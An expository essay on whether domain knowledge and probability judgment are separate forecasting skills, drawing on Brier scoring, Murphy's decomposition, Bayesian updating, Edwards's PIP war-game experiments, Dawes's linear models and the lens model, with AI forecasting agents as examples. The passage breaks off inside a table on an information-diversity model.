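# Domain knowledge and probability judgment as separate skills in human and AI forecasters

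## From facts to a probability

Probabilistic forecasting means giving a numerical probability for a future event, such as a 60% chance of rain tomorrow or a 30% chance that a parliament passes a bill by December. Meteorologists have done this for generations. Economists, intelligence analysts, prediction market traders and entrants in forecasting tournaments also do it, and in the past few years AI language models have started to as well. All of these forecasters need facts about the subject, but they also have to judge how likely those facts make the event.

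Researchers disagree about whether domain knowledge and probability judgment are separate skills. If a model forecasts badly because it lacks facts, its developers should give it better search tools; if it has the facts but weighs them badly, more searching will not help much. An organisation choosing between a subject specialist and a practised generalist faces much the same problem.

### One bill, three forecasts

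In October 2025 it was uncertain whether the lower house of Brazil's Congress would pass a bill on the circular economy (broadly, reuse and recycling) before the end of the year. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) included this among 1,417 questions for AI systems. It used pastcasting, in which the outcomes were already known but the systems could search only a frozen store of web pages from before each answer came out.

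The evidence was mixed. The chamber had repeatedly put the bill on its agenda during 2025 without voting on it. In early September, industry groups called the text a "legislative monster". On 24 September, the government, the opposition and business reached a deal meant to settle those complaints. Brazil was also due to host COP30, the UN climate summit, in November. A group of environmentally minded legislators had asked the chamber's leadership to have the bill ready as part of what Brazil would present there.

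Liptay and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that planned its own searches and chose what to read. In the first run, it made 17 searches, all about bill numbers and procedure, didn't find the summit, and forecast 30%. In a second run, it found the summit through a broader query but forecast only 35%, because it still gave heavy weight to the bill's record of stalling. A stronger forecasting system that the researchers had built forecast 70% and cited the summit as a powerful reason for the house to act. The house passed the bill on 29 October, twelve days before the summit opened.

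A forecaster has to take three steps to reach a number like these. One is finding the facts, where the first run fell short. Another is judging what each fact implies, such as how much more likely a stalled environmental bill is to pass when the country is about to host a climate summit. The second run had that fact and gave it very little weight. The last is combining everything into one probability, which is harder than adding up points for and against because facts overlap. The September deal was supposed to resolve the September complaints, so a forecaster who still counts the complaints at full strength makes a mistake even though every fact on the list is true. The researchers say Opus 4.6 made this mistake.

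Domain knowledge is the facts about a subject that a forecaster knows or can find, including which facts matter. The aggregation step is turning the facts in hand into one probability. Judging what a fact implies could belong to either. For example, recognizing that a host government wants a climate law to show its guests is arguably knowledge of Brazilian politics and arguably part of weighing the evidence. A good part of the dispute is about how to classify such judgments.

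Confusingly, many writers also use "aggregation" to mean pooling, which is combining the probabilities of several forecasters, for instance averaging 30%, 35% and 70% to get 45%. Pooling starts from finished probabilities, so the person who does it doesn't need to know anything about Brazil. It can also work very well without anybody weighing evidence better. Sanders (1963), who studied weather forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the average of two or more forecasters of similar experience beat the best individual.

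The Brazilian result alone cannot show that 70% was right and 30% was wrong. Events to which a good forecaster gives 30% should happen about three times in ten, and this may have been one of those times. The model's move from 30% to 35% is also weak evidence of how much the summit affected its forecast, because the same agent gives different answers when run again on the same question. When Liptay and colleagues ran it eight times on each of 200 hard questions, the standard deviation of its probabilities for a question averaged about 8 percentage points. Judging forecasters requires many questions and a way to score the forecasts.

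### Scoring a set of forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast on the Brazilian bill scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. A forecaster who says 50% to every question scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

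Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score to remove the temptation for US Weather Bureau forecasters to report something other than what they believed in order to score better. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters expect their best score when they report the chance they believe. Brier added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale.

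Some AI benchmarks convert the Brier score into a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on this index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

The Brier score mixes two qualities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the example of statements to which a person assigns 80%. If 80% of them turn out true in the long run, the person is calibrated; if only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. Resolution (some papers call it refinement) is how well a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that will not. Sanders called resolution sorting and calibration labeling. Forecasters sort cases into groups from less to more likely, then label each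 group with a number.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the two fit together in the score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are both calculated by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and the base rate, which is the share of all events that happened, again averaged over all forecasts. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

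Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, each about whether an event will happen, and 50 of the events do. Forecaster A is very confident, giving 99% to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 1% to the other 50, of which 10 happen. Forecaster B is cautious, giving 60% to 50 events, of which 30 happen, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 happen.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
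|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (99% and 1%) | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.196 |
| B (60% and 40%) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| A relabelled (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |

B is perfectly calibrated, while A is badly overconfident, with 20 of its 100 forecasts both confident and wrong. Those 20 errors, with a penalty of 0.98 each, account for almost all of A's score of 0.196. A still scores much better than B because its two groups differ widely (80% against 20%) and B's barely differ.

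In the bottom row, someone has used A's record to replace every 99% with 80% and every 1% with 20%. The score falls to 0.160 without A needing to learn anything new. Relabelling can't improve B's forecasts, because B's labels are already right. Zhu and Ebert give the general rule in forecast verification that statistical correction can always fix calibration after the event but cannot improve resolution. The table also gives a quicker way to think about Murphy's terms, which *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* works out in general. Calibration error is the gap between the original and the relabelled forecasts (0.196 − 0.160), and resolution is the gap between the relabelled forecasts and a constant forecast of the base rate (0.250 − 0.160).

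The repair is less reliable in practice because the 80% comes from the same 50 questions used to compute the new score. With so few questions, the standard error on that share is nearly 6 points, so A's true rate on such questions might be 75% or 85%. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows more generally that a partition computed from a finite record makes the score attainable by relabelling look better than it is.

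Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, argued that psychologists cared too much about calibration, using the example of two stock analysts. One is perfectly calibrated, so prices rise on 20% of the occasions when he says 20% and on 70% of those when he says 70%. When the other says 20%, the price always rises, and when he says 70%, it never does. A smart investor would hire the second analyst and bet against his forecasts. Yates saw calibration as the ability to assign the right numerical labels, and resolution as the more basic skill.

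That is persuasive as long as the investor has the analyst's record and can interpret it. Someone who has to take a single forecast at face value needs the forecaster to be calibrated. A trader who believed forecaster A's 99% and paid 95 cents for contracts worth a dollar when the event happens would lose an average of 15 cents on each one.

Calibration is a poor guide to who forecasts well. Among the four AI agents that Liptay and colleagues compared, xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta had the smallest calibration error, 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165. Opus 4.6 had a slightly larger calibration error, 0.005, and the best Brier score, 0.131. Opus did better because its resolution was higher, 0.073 against Grok's 0.039. The researchers compare Grok to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day and never looks at the radar.

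Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, found a similar mismatch among newer models on 287 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored within one point of each other on the Brier Index, at 57.5 and 58.4, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.110 for Opus 5.5, nearly twice Astra's 0.058. This measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into ten bins and averages the absolute gaps, whereas Murphy's term squares them. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was not enough to show how useful the forecasts were.

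### Combining two clues

Scores describe the finished forecasts. What a forecaster ought to do with the evidence beforehand is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Then:

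odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The natural starting point is the base rate, or how often events of that kind happen. The forecaster expresses it as odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence in turn. This requires the pieces to be independent, meaning that once you know the outcome, seeing one tells you nothing more about whether you will see the next.

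Wang and colleagues asked eight AI models to estimate, as of 1 July 2026, the chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate at 2.50% at its 16 July meeting. The bank had held the rate eight times in a row up to May, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea raises policy rate by 25 bps to 2.75 pct* (2026). Without search tools, the models extrapolated from that run and put the chance of another hold at 60% to 83%. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote, that the governor had given guidance about what was coming, and that inflation was speeding up. None of them then put the chance above 30%. The bank raised the rate to 2.75%.

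Bayes' rule, applied backwards to those numbers, gives the weight that the models' answers imply for the new findings, though the models presumably did no such calculation. Going from 83% to 30% means going from odds of about 4.9 to 1 on a hold to about 0.43 to 1. A model that started at 83% therefore answered as if the new findings, taken together, were at least 11 times more probable before a rise than before a hold. For a model that started at 60%, the factor is at least 3.5. The same calculation on the Brazilian bill gives a factor of about 1.3 for the step from 30% to 35%, and 5.4 for the distance between 30% and 70%. Those two factors are only suggestive, since the forecasts differed in more than the summit.

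Nobody knows the correct ratios for real questions, so an invented example with known ratios is useful. The example again has 100 questions, and 50 of the events come true. Each question comes with two independent clues, and each clue points to the correct answer 80% of the time. A clue that points to "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one that points to "no" has a ratio of 1/4.

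Of the 50 events that happen, both clues point to "yes" in 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32 cases. Of the 50 that do not happen, both clues point to "yes" in 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2 cases. So both clues point to "yes" 34 times, and the event happens in 32 of them. By symmetry, both point to "no" 34 times, and the event happens in 2 of them. The clues conflict on the remaining 32 questions, where the event happens half the time.

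A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule starts from odds of 1 to 1. Two clues for "yes" give 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. Two clues for "no" give 6%, and one clue for each answer leaves the odds at 1 to 1, or 50%. The table compares this with two other ways of handling the same clues.

| | Both "yes" | Clues disagree | Both "no" | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
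| Multiplies both ratios | 94% | 50% | 6% | 0 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Uses only one clue | 80% | 80% or 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Averages the two clues' probabilities | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.014 | 0.132 | 0.131 |

(The figures are rounded, so the last row does not add up exactly.)

The forecaster with one clue says 80% on 50 questions, of which 40 happen, and 20% on the other 50, of which 10 happen. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so a chart of stated against observed frequencies would not show that the forecaster used only half the evidence. The loss appears only in the resolution, which is 0.090 instead of the 0.132 possible with both clues, and an observer would need to know that the second clue existed to notice it.

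Averaging is a different mistake. Each clue by itself justifies 80% or 20%, and the forecaster who averages takes the midpoint, as people commonly do when they feel that two arguments "both suggest about 80%". But two independent reasons for 80% are together a stronger reason than either, and the right answer is 94%. This forecaster is underconfident. The sorting, however, is as good as it could be: the three groups are the same three groups that Bayes' rule produces, only with the wrong labels on two of them. Somebody with a long enough record could change 80% to 94% and 20% to 6% and recover the full 0.118. (Pooling can run into this as well. If two people hold one clue each and a third person averages their probabilities, the result is the same 80%, 50% and 20%.)

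If the two clues are not independent, combining them as if they were makes the forecaster overconfident. When two newspapers carry the same leak and the forecaster counts it twice, the forecast is 94% where the true probability is 80%. The Brier score is then 0.180, which is worse than if the forecaster had read only one of the newspapers.

So bad aggregation can damage calibration, as averaging and double counting do, or damage resolution but not calibration, as ignoring a clue does. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecaster has combined the facts well. Forecaster A's record also showed that a badly calibrated forecaster can still be quite good at sorting.

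Two forecasters could both produce the one-clue row of the table for different reasons. One never found the second clue, while the other read it and gave it no weight. The first lacked domain knowledge and the second went wrong in the aggregation step, but their 100 probabilities are identical, and so is any score computed from them. Yates made a related point about training, that a forecaster can improve resolution only by using different information or by using the same information differently. The score alone cannot show which of these has happened.

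Some people think aggregation, the step of combining facts into a probability, is a separate skill that a person can have without deep knowledge of a subject and can carry from one subject to the next. Winkler and Murphy made a similar distinction in 1968 between the "normative" goodness of a probability, its coherence and honesty, and its "substantive" goodness, the knowledge that went into it. Others think forecasts depend mostly on information, so forecasters with the same facts will mostly arrive at similar numbers. Still others think aggregation and domain knowledge cannot be separated, because knowing how much a fact should move a forecast is already a large part of knowing the subject.

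## The case that aggregation is a separate skill

A probability can be bad in more than one way, and the case for a separate aggregation skill starts there. Winkler and Murphy (1968) meant their normative standard (coherence and honesty) and their substantive one (agreement with what happens) for evaluating weather forecasters. Heinrich (1971), in *Expert Opinion About Uncertainty*, gives the example of two people who forecast tomorrow's rain, one at 20% and the other at 90%. It rains, so the 90% looks better substantively. But if both people privately put the chance at about 20%, the one who said 20% did better by the normative standard, because the other announced a number he didn't believe. (Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, later added a third standard, whether the forecasts help anyone make better decisions.)

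Coherence requires a forecaster to combine her beliefs correctly as well as report them honestly. Suppose she thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, then sees the barometer fall, and believes that such a fall is four times as probable before rain as before a dry day. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 4 to 1 for rain, or a probability of 80%. If she says 65%, she has contradicted herself, and an observer can tell this without knowing any meteorology or waiting to see whether it rains. Judging whether the fall really is four times as probable before rain does require knowledge of weather.

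So the two mistakes are logically different, but they may not reflect separate abilities, since the people who know most about barometers might also be the best at multiplying. Two main lines of experiments address this question, one on how people revise probabilities and one on how experts combine cues.

### A computer that does the multiplying

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, designed a system in the early 1960s that divides the work at exactly this point. In a Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP, people look at each new item of information and state only its likelihood ratio. A computer starts from some prior odds and multiplies in the ratios one after another. Nobody in the system ever has to say how probable the event is. (Some AI forecasting software now splits the job in a similar way.)

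Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report to the US Air Force, uses missile warnings to explain the reasoning. No table of past frequencies gives the probability that Russia would launch 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour, so someone who knows about Russia and satellites has to estimate it. The remaining work is arithmetic, which Edwards thought people should never do when a machine is available to do it.

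To test the idea, Edwards, Lawrence Phillips, William Hays and Barbara Goodman invented a world set in 1975, in which NATO had collapsed, the Russian leadership was split between Stalinists and moderates, and China had recently won a border war. They taught this history to student volunteers for about ten hours, gave them a hard two-hour exam and kept the 36 with the best marks, two of whom did not finish the study. Each student worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar stations, spies and satellites. One report was that two squadrons of submarines had left Vladivostok, probably on exercises. After every report, the student compared each of five possible wars with continued peace. Every scenario started at odds of 5 to 1 for peace.

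The researchers first tried to do the PIP job themselves by estimating the probability of each item under each hypothesis, but couldn't. A report that a diplomatic reception served a cake with candied flowers is more probable than one that specifies candied edelweiss, whatever Russia is planning. Such irrelevant details affected the probabilities far more than anything else did. Likelihood ratios solved the problem because an irrelevant detail lowers both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels.

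Only the PIP group gave likelihood ratios. The other three groups combined the evidence in their heads and reported their updated conclusions in different forms. One form was insurance prices, which the researchers meant to resemble how commanders already worked. The table's figures for these three groups are based on the ratios implied by each change in their answers.

| Group | What each person stated after every item | Final odds on war where PIP reached 99 to 1 | Ratios above 2 to 1 in either direction, out of 5,400 |
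|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Likelihood ratio of the new item | 99 to 1 | 105 |
| POP | Odds so far | 4.0 to 1 | 16 |
| PUP | Probability so far | 4.6 to 1 | 14 |
| PEP | Fair price for insurance against the war | 1.9 to 1 | 10 |

Evidence that took the PIP group to 99% took the POP and PUP groups to about 80% and the PEP group to 66%. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) reports odds of 4.5 to 1 for the next best system. The groups largely agreed about which scenarios pointed to war, since PIP's final odds correlated at 0.85 or more with those of every other group, but they disagreed about how far the evidence should move the odds. In the terms of Murphy's decomposition, they sorted the cases in much the same way but gave them different probabilities, as the forecaster who averages two clues does.

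Nobody can say whether war would have broken out in an invented 1975, so the experiment shows that PIP gave more extreme odds but not that it was more accurate. Edwards knew this and proposed judging such systems by how little evidence they need to reach the agreed diagnosis, but a system that exaggerates the weight of every item would also do well on that test. Small errors also compound when a computer multiplies them. If someone judges each of 60 meaningless reports to be 1.1 times as probable before a war as in peacetime, the computer multiplies the odds of war by about 300.

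A follow-up experiment fits the separate-skill view better. Edwards's team had 11 of the same students estimate likelihood ratios again, and showed six of them the system's running odds as they worked. Both groups had the same training and read the same kind of reports, but the six who saw the display gave the reports less weight, moving the odds only about 65% as far, on a logarithmic scale, as the other five. The six seem to have adjusted their ratios until the display showed an answer they liked.

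### Why people revise too little

Edwards expected PIP to win because people in laboratory experiments kept moving their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires, which psychologists call conservatism. Phillips and Edwards demonstrated it with bags of poker chips. Some bags were 60% blue and 40% red, and the others were 40% blue and 60% red. They picked a bag at random, drew chips from it with replacement, and asked people for the probability that the bag was mostly blue. When they had drawn 25 more blue chips than red, the right answer was above 99.99%, but people answered between 80% and 90%.

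Conservatism has three possible explanations. People may think each blue chip is weaker evidence than it is. They may understand single chips but lose some of the evidence when they combine them. Or they may know the answer is near 100% but be reluctant to say so. Only the second explanation would make conservatism a failure of aggregation.

Edwards favoured misaggregation as the explanation. In an experiment with Phillips and Hays, he showed students the exact probability of each piece of evidence under each of four hypotheses, so they had no need to estimate it. They still answered between 50% and 75% when the correct answer was 95%. People who stated odds, or moved a pointer along a logarithmic scale, gave more extreme answers than people who stated probabilities, but they still fell short of Bayes' rule. PIP's win in the war game doesn't settle whether people have trouble combining evidence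 or stating extreme numbers, because someone who judges one small item at a time doesn't have to do either.

Phillips, whose doctoral dissertation forms part of Edwards's report, found a way to distinguish misperception from misaggregation. He recruited six editors of the University of Michigan's student newspaper, and a computer counted how often each of 30 letter pairs began or ended a word in their own editorials. TH was about 12 times as common at the start of words as at the end, and HE was ten times as common at the end as at the start, largely because writers use "the" so much. The editors estimated these ratios for each pair. They also played a version of the poker chip game, in which Phillips drew ten letter pairs from an imaginary bag of word beginnings or of word endings, and after each draw the editors gave odds on which bag it was. Phillips could then compare the correct odds,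 the odds implied by multiplying an editor's own ratios, and the odds the editor gave.

The editors were mediocre at judging single pairs and much worse at combining them. The logarithms of their ratios correlated with those of the true ratios at 0.50 on a first attempt and 0.60 on a second, and five of the six editors understated how much the pairs differed. Phillips also measured how strongly each editor's ratios responded to the true ones, with 1 meaning full weight. This measure averaged 0.67 for the ratios the editors stated pair by pair on the second attempt, and 0.16 for the ratios implied by their running odds. When updating those odds, the editors watched for TH and HE and treated most other pairs as if they meant nothing. So some of the conservatism came from misperception, and more of it appeared only when the editors had to combine the pairs.

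A dislike of extreme answers can't explain much of this. The editors could give odds of up to a million to one, and several told Phillips they saw no point in going above 29,000 to 1. Yet after ten letter pairs their typical odds were only about 2 or 3 to 1, as far as one can reconstruct from his summary figures.

The same data show that multiplying ratios can also compound the errors in them. The editors tended to favor word beginnings whatever the pair was, and over ten draws that bias was multiplied ten times. It was enough to make one set of odds calculated from the editors' own ratios favor the wrong bag. Phillips could remove the bias with a statistical correction only because he had the true counts, which someone estimating the chance of war doesn't have.

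Heinrich describes mixed results with PIP at other laboratories. Kaplan and Newman asked people to infer an enemy's target from where bombs fell, and found PIP better in two experiments and no different in a third. Briggs and Schum found it better with reliable data but worse with less reliable data, except at the lowest reliability. When Schum gave people interdependent items of evidence and information about the dependence, they combined the items with little conservatism. That matters because a machine that simply multiplies would count overlapping items twice. Heinrich still judged the evidence favourable to PIP, at least for military tasks. But she suspected that experts with 20 years on the job would have a better feel for evidence than trained students, which would reduce PIP's advantage.

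### Experts who pick well and add badly

Meanwhile, psychologists had been comparing experts with formulas on problems with real outcomes. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed 20 studies in which a clinician and a formula predicted the same thing, and the formula did as well or better in all but one. Later reviewers distinguished gathering information from combining it, and found that combining it by formula was generally better than combining it by judgment.

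Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. They know what to look for and whether each sign counts for or against an outcome. He noted that chess grandmasters consider no more moves than lesser experts, but know which moves to look at.

His main illustration was a study by Hillel Einhorn (1972). Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. They coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a regression formula using the doctors' own codings did predict survival. The doctors had evidently seen something useful on the slides and failed to combine it into an overall rating that predicted survival.

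This is the clearest example of the pattern, though the comparison slightly favors the formula because the doctors rated severity rather than survival time, while the regression took its weights from the survival data.

Dawes's other comparisons used weights that were not derived from the outcomes. He called a linear model, a weighted sum of the cues, "proper" if its weights are fitted to known outcomes and "improper" if they are chosen any other way, such as by setting them all equal. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of the tasks he reports. The formula in the third column uses weights chosen to imitate the judges' answers. The random weights have the right sign but are otherwise arbitrary, and each figure for them is an average over 10,000 sets. The last column shows weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

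| What the judges predicted | Judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients, from 11 test scores (29 psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, from ten measures (80 Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
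| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students (the admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists individually did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula. The admissions result is much weaker than it looks because it covers only 23 students, and the committee had already used its ratings to reject applicants, which tends to shrink any correlation among those admitted.

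Arbitrary weights do so well because weighted sums of the same cues give similar scores as long as the weights have the right signs. Suppose two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, each have variance 1. One person scores cases by 2X + Y and another by X + 2Y, so they disagree about which cue matters more. The covariance of their scores is 2 + 2 = 4, and each score has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the scores correlate at 4/5 = 0.80. If the cues are positively correlated, the correlation between the scores is even higher.

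The imitation column bears most directly on aggregation. A formula that copies a judge's weights, a method called bootstrapping, did better than the judge. The usual explanation was that the formula keeps the judge's policy and removes the day-to-day variation in applying it. However, random weights did about as well as the copied ones, or better. This suggests that the judges knew whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, but their particular weights added nothing more that Dawes could detect, and much of their loss in accuracy came from applying the weights inconsistently.

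Dawes knew of one published study in which formulas that imitated experts did not beat them. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas that imitated them classified 72% correctly. Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios in the same data, and 72% of the formulas then beat the officers they imitated. Ranking the firms by assets divided by liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

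In 1991 Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson described a paradox in the research on expert judgment. Experts know more than novices and make judgments differently, but in many fields they predict hardly any better than novices and worse than simple statistical rules. One cause they discussed is that experts tend to use complex rules in which the meaning of one cue depends on another. These rules often fit a memorable case but predict later cases poorly.

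All of these comparisons use correlations, which measure how well judgments sort cases but not how well calibrated they are. So the judges in Dawes's studies had a more basic problem than Edwards's students, who largely agreed with PIP on the order but differed in how far they moved their estimates.

### The lens model equation

How much of a judge's error comes from bad weights, how much from inconsistency and how much from an outcome that nobody could have predicted? The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, gives a way to work this out. The researcher takes a set of cases and fits two regressions to the same cues. One predicts the outcome. The other predicts the judge's answers. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the quantities that follow:

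- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the environment is.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the weighted sum that best imitates them. It measures consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. Karelaia and Hogarth call it matching, and other researchers call it knowledge.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

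The judge's accuracy, rₐ, is the correlation between answers and outcomes, and the equation is:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The derivation starts by rescaling the outcomes and the answers to variance 1, so that their correlation equals their covariance. Each is the sum of a part that the cues predict and a leftover. The predicted part and the leftover have standard deviations Rₑ and √(1 − Rₑ²) for the outcomes, and Rₛ and √(1 − Rₛ²) for the answers. The covariance therefore has four terms. The two that pair a predicted part with a leftover are zero, because a regression's leftovers are uncorrelated with every cue and therefore with any weighted sum of them. The covariance of the two predicted parts is their correlation times their standard deviations, G × Rₑ × Rₛ. Likewise, the covariance of the two leftovers is C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

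Suppose the right weights for two cues are 2 and 1, and a judge has them backwards, so that G is 0.80 as in the calculation above. Let Rₑ be 0.80, Rₛ be 0.75 and C be zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.48. Teaching her the right weights would raise it to 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Replacing her with a formula that consistently applies her backwards weights would raise it to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. So even a judge with the wrong weights could gain more from consistency than from knowledge. No weighted sum of these two cues can exceed an accuracy of 0.80, the limit set by the environment.

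C reflects knowledge outside the formula. If the judge notices something relevant that isn't among the cues, her residuals will correlate with the outcome's. With C at 0.30, her accuracy rises from 0.48 to 0.60. When C is above about 0.40, she is more accurate than the formula that imitates her.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the published meta-analysis, covers 249 task environments from 86 papers. The figures here come from Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, which covers 259 environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, with averages of 0.81 for matching, 0.80 for consistency, 0.79 for predictability and only 0.05 for C. Formulas that imitated the judges had an average accuracy of 0.64 and were more accurate than the judges in every category of task the researchers compared.

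Multiplying the averages for predictability and consistency gives a rough estimate of what these judges would have achieved with perfect weights, about 0.63. So inconsistency and wrong weights reduced their accuracy by about the same amount. Judges matched the environment less well when there were more than three cues (0.71 against 0.88), as one would expect if combining cues is the hard part. But consistency didn't fall as the number of cues rose.

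Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts matched their environments less well than novices did, 0.68 against 0.83, though the experts also had harder problems. After the researchers adjusted for how predictable the problems were, experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching their environments, and no more accurate overall.

Inconsistency clearly belongs to the aggregation step, since an inconsistent judge gives the same facts different weight on different occasions. G is harder to place, like the weight of the climate summit in the Brazilian forecast, and the researchers who call it knowledge are treating it as separate from aggregation.

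### The objection about ready-made cues

In most of these studies, the judge gets a list of cues, such as college grades, that someone has already selected and turned into numbers. In the Brazilian example, that would be like giving the AI agent a list that already included the climate summit, with a score beside each item. A critic can say that the researchers remove the part of forecasting in which experts excel and then conclude that experts forecast poorly. Dawes's own claim covers only this kind of comparison. He could find no study in which clinical judgment did better than a formula when both used the same codable information.

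Dawes argued that formulas need experts to choose the variables and say which way they point, and that this is what expertise consists of. Giving everyone the same cues helps test whether aggregation is a separate skill, because it holds the information fixed. Not all the experiments do this. Einhorn's doctors had to work out for themselves what the slides showed, and Edwards's students read paragraphs about submarines and boot factories and had to judge how strong the evidence was.

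Karelaia and Hogarth could partly check the objection, because judges in some of their studies had to identify or estimate the cues themselves. Across all the studies, this made no reliable difference to accuracy. Among tasks with more than three cues, however, accuracy averaged 0.62 in the 27 environments where judges had to find the cues and 0.46 in the 67 where the experimenter supplied them. Across all the studies, C was also higher when judges had to find the cues (0.13 against 0.03), which suggests that they were using information the researchers had left out of the formula. The formula still had an advantage in those studies, but a smaller one.

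The comparison can't show that looking for cues improves judgment, because the tasks differed in more than whether the cues were supplied. It does suggest that the studies with ready-made cues exaggerate how far experts fall short of a formula. The judges who had to find more than three cues also weighted them better (matching of 0.80 against 0.67) but were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83). In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, Winkler and Murphy raised a related doubt about conservatism, using it as a test case for whether findings from artificial laboratory tasks carry over to realistic ones.

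## The case that information does most of the work

Giving every judge the same cues makes it easier to study how people combine evidence, but forecasters outside the laboratory have to find their own. Most of the differences between them may arise in that search. On this view, someone who says 70% when others say 30% has usually read something the others missed, and their apparent skill at judging odds is mostly better research. The first run on the Brazilian bill fits this view, since the agent never found information about the climate summit.

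Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) put the idea into mathematical form in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, a paper on how best to pool forecasts. They assumed that every forecaster weighs evidence perfectly, so that forecasters disagree only because they use different information.

### Many small signals

Suppose an event happens if a very large number of small signals, some for it and some against, add up to more than zero. Before a forecaster sees any of the signals, their total follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so the event has a 50% probability.

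Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the signals. Call the share they see δ and the sum they see x. A forecaster with δ = 0.4 sees 40% of the signals. The sum of the other 60% is still unknown, and it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.6. The event happens if x plus the unseen sum is above zero. The calibrated forecast is therefore the chance that the unseen sum is greater than −x:

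p = Φ(x / √(1 − δ))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

Better-informed forecasters give more extreme probabilities for two reasons. Their x tends to be further from zero, because its standard deviation is √δ, and the divisor √(1 − δ) is smaller, because fewer unseen signals could outweigh the ones they have seen. A forecaster who sees no signals always says 50%, and one who sees them all is always certain and right.

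The table applies the formula to four forecasters. The second column gives the forecast when x is one standard deviation above zero.

| Share of signals seen | Forecast on moderately good news | Forecasts below 10% or above 90% | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 1% | 0.218 |
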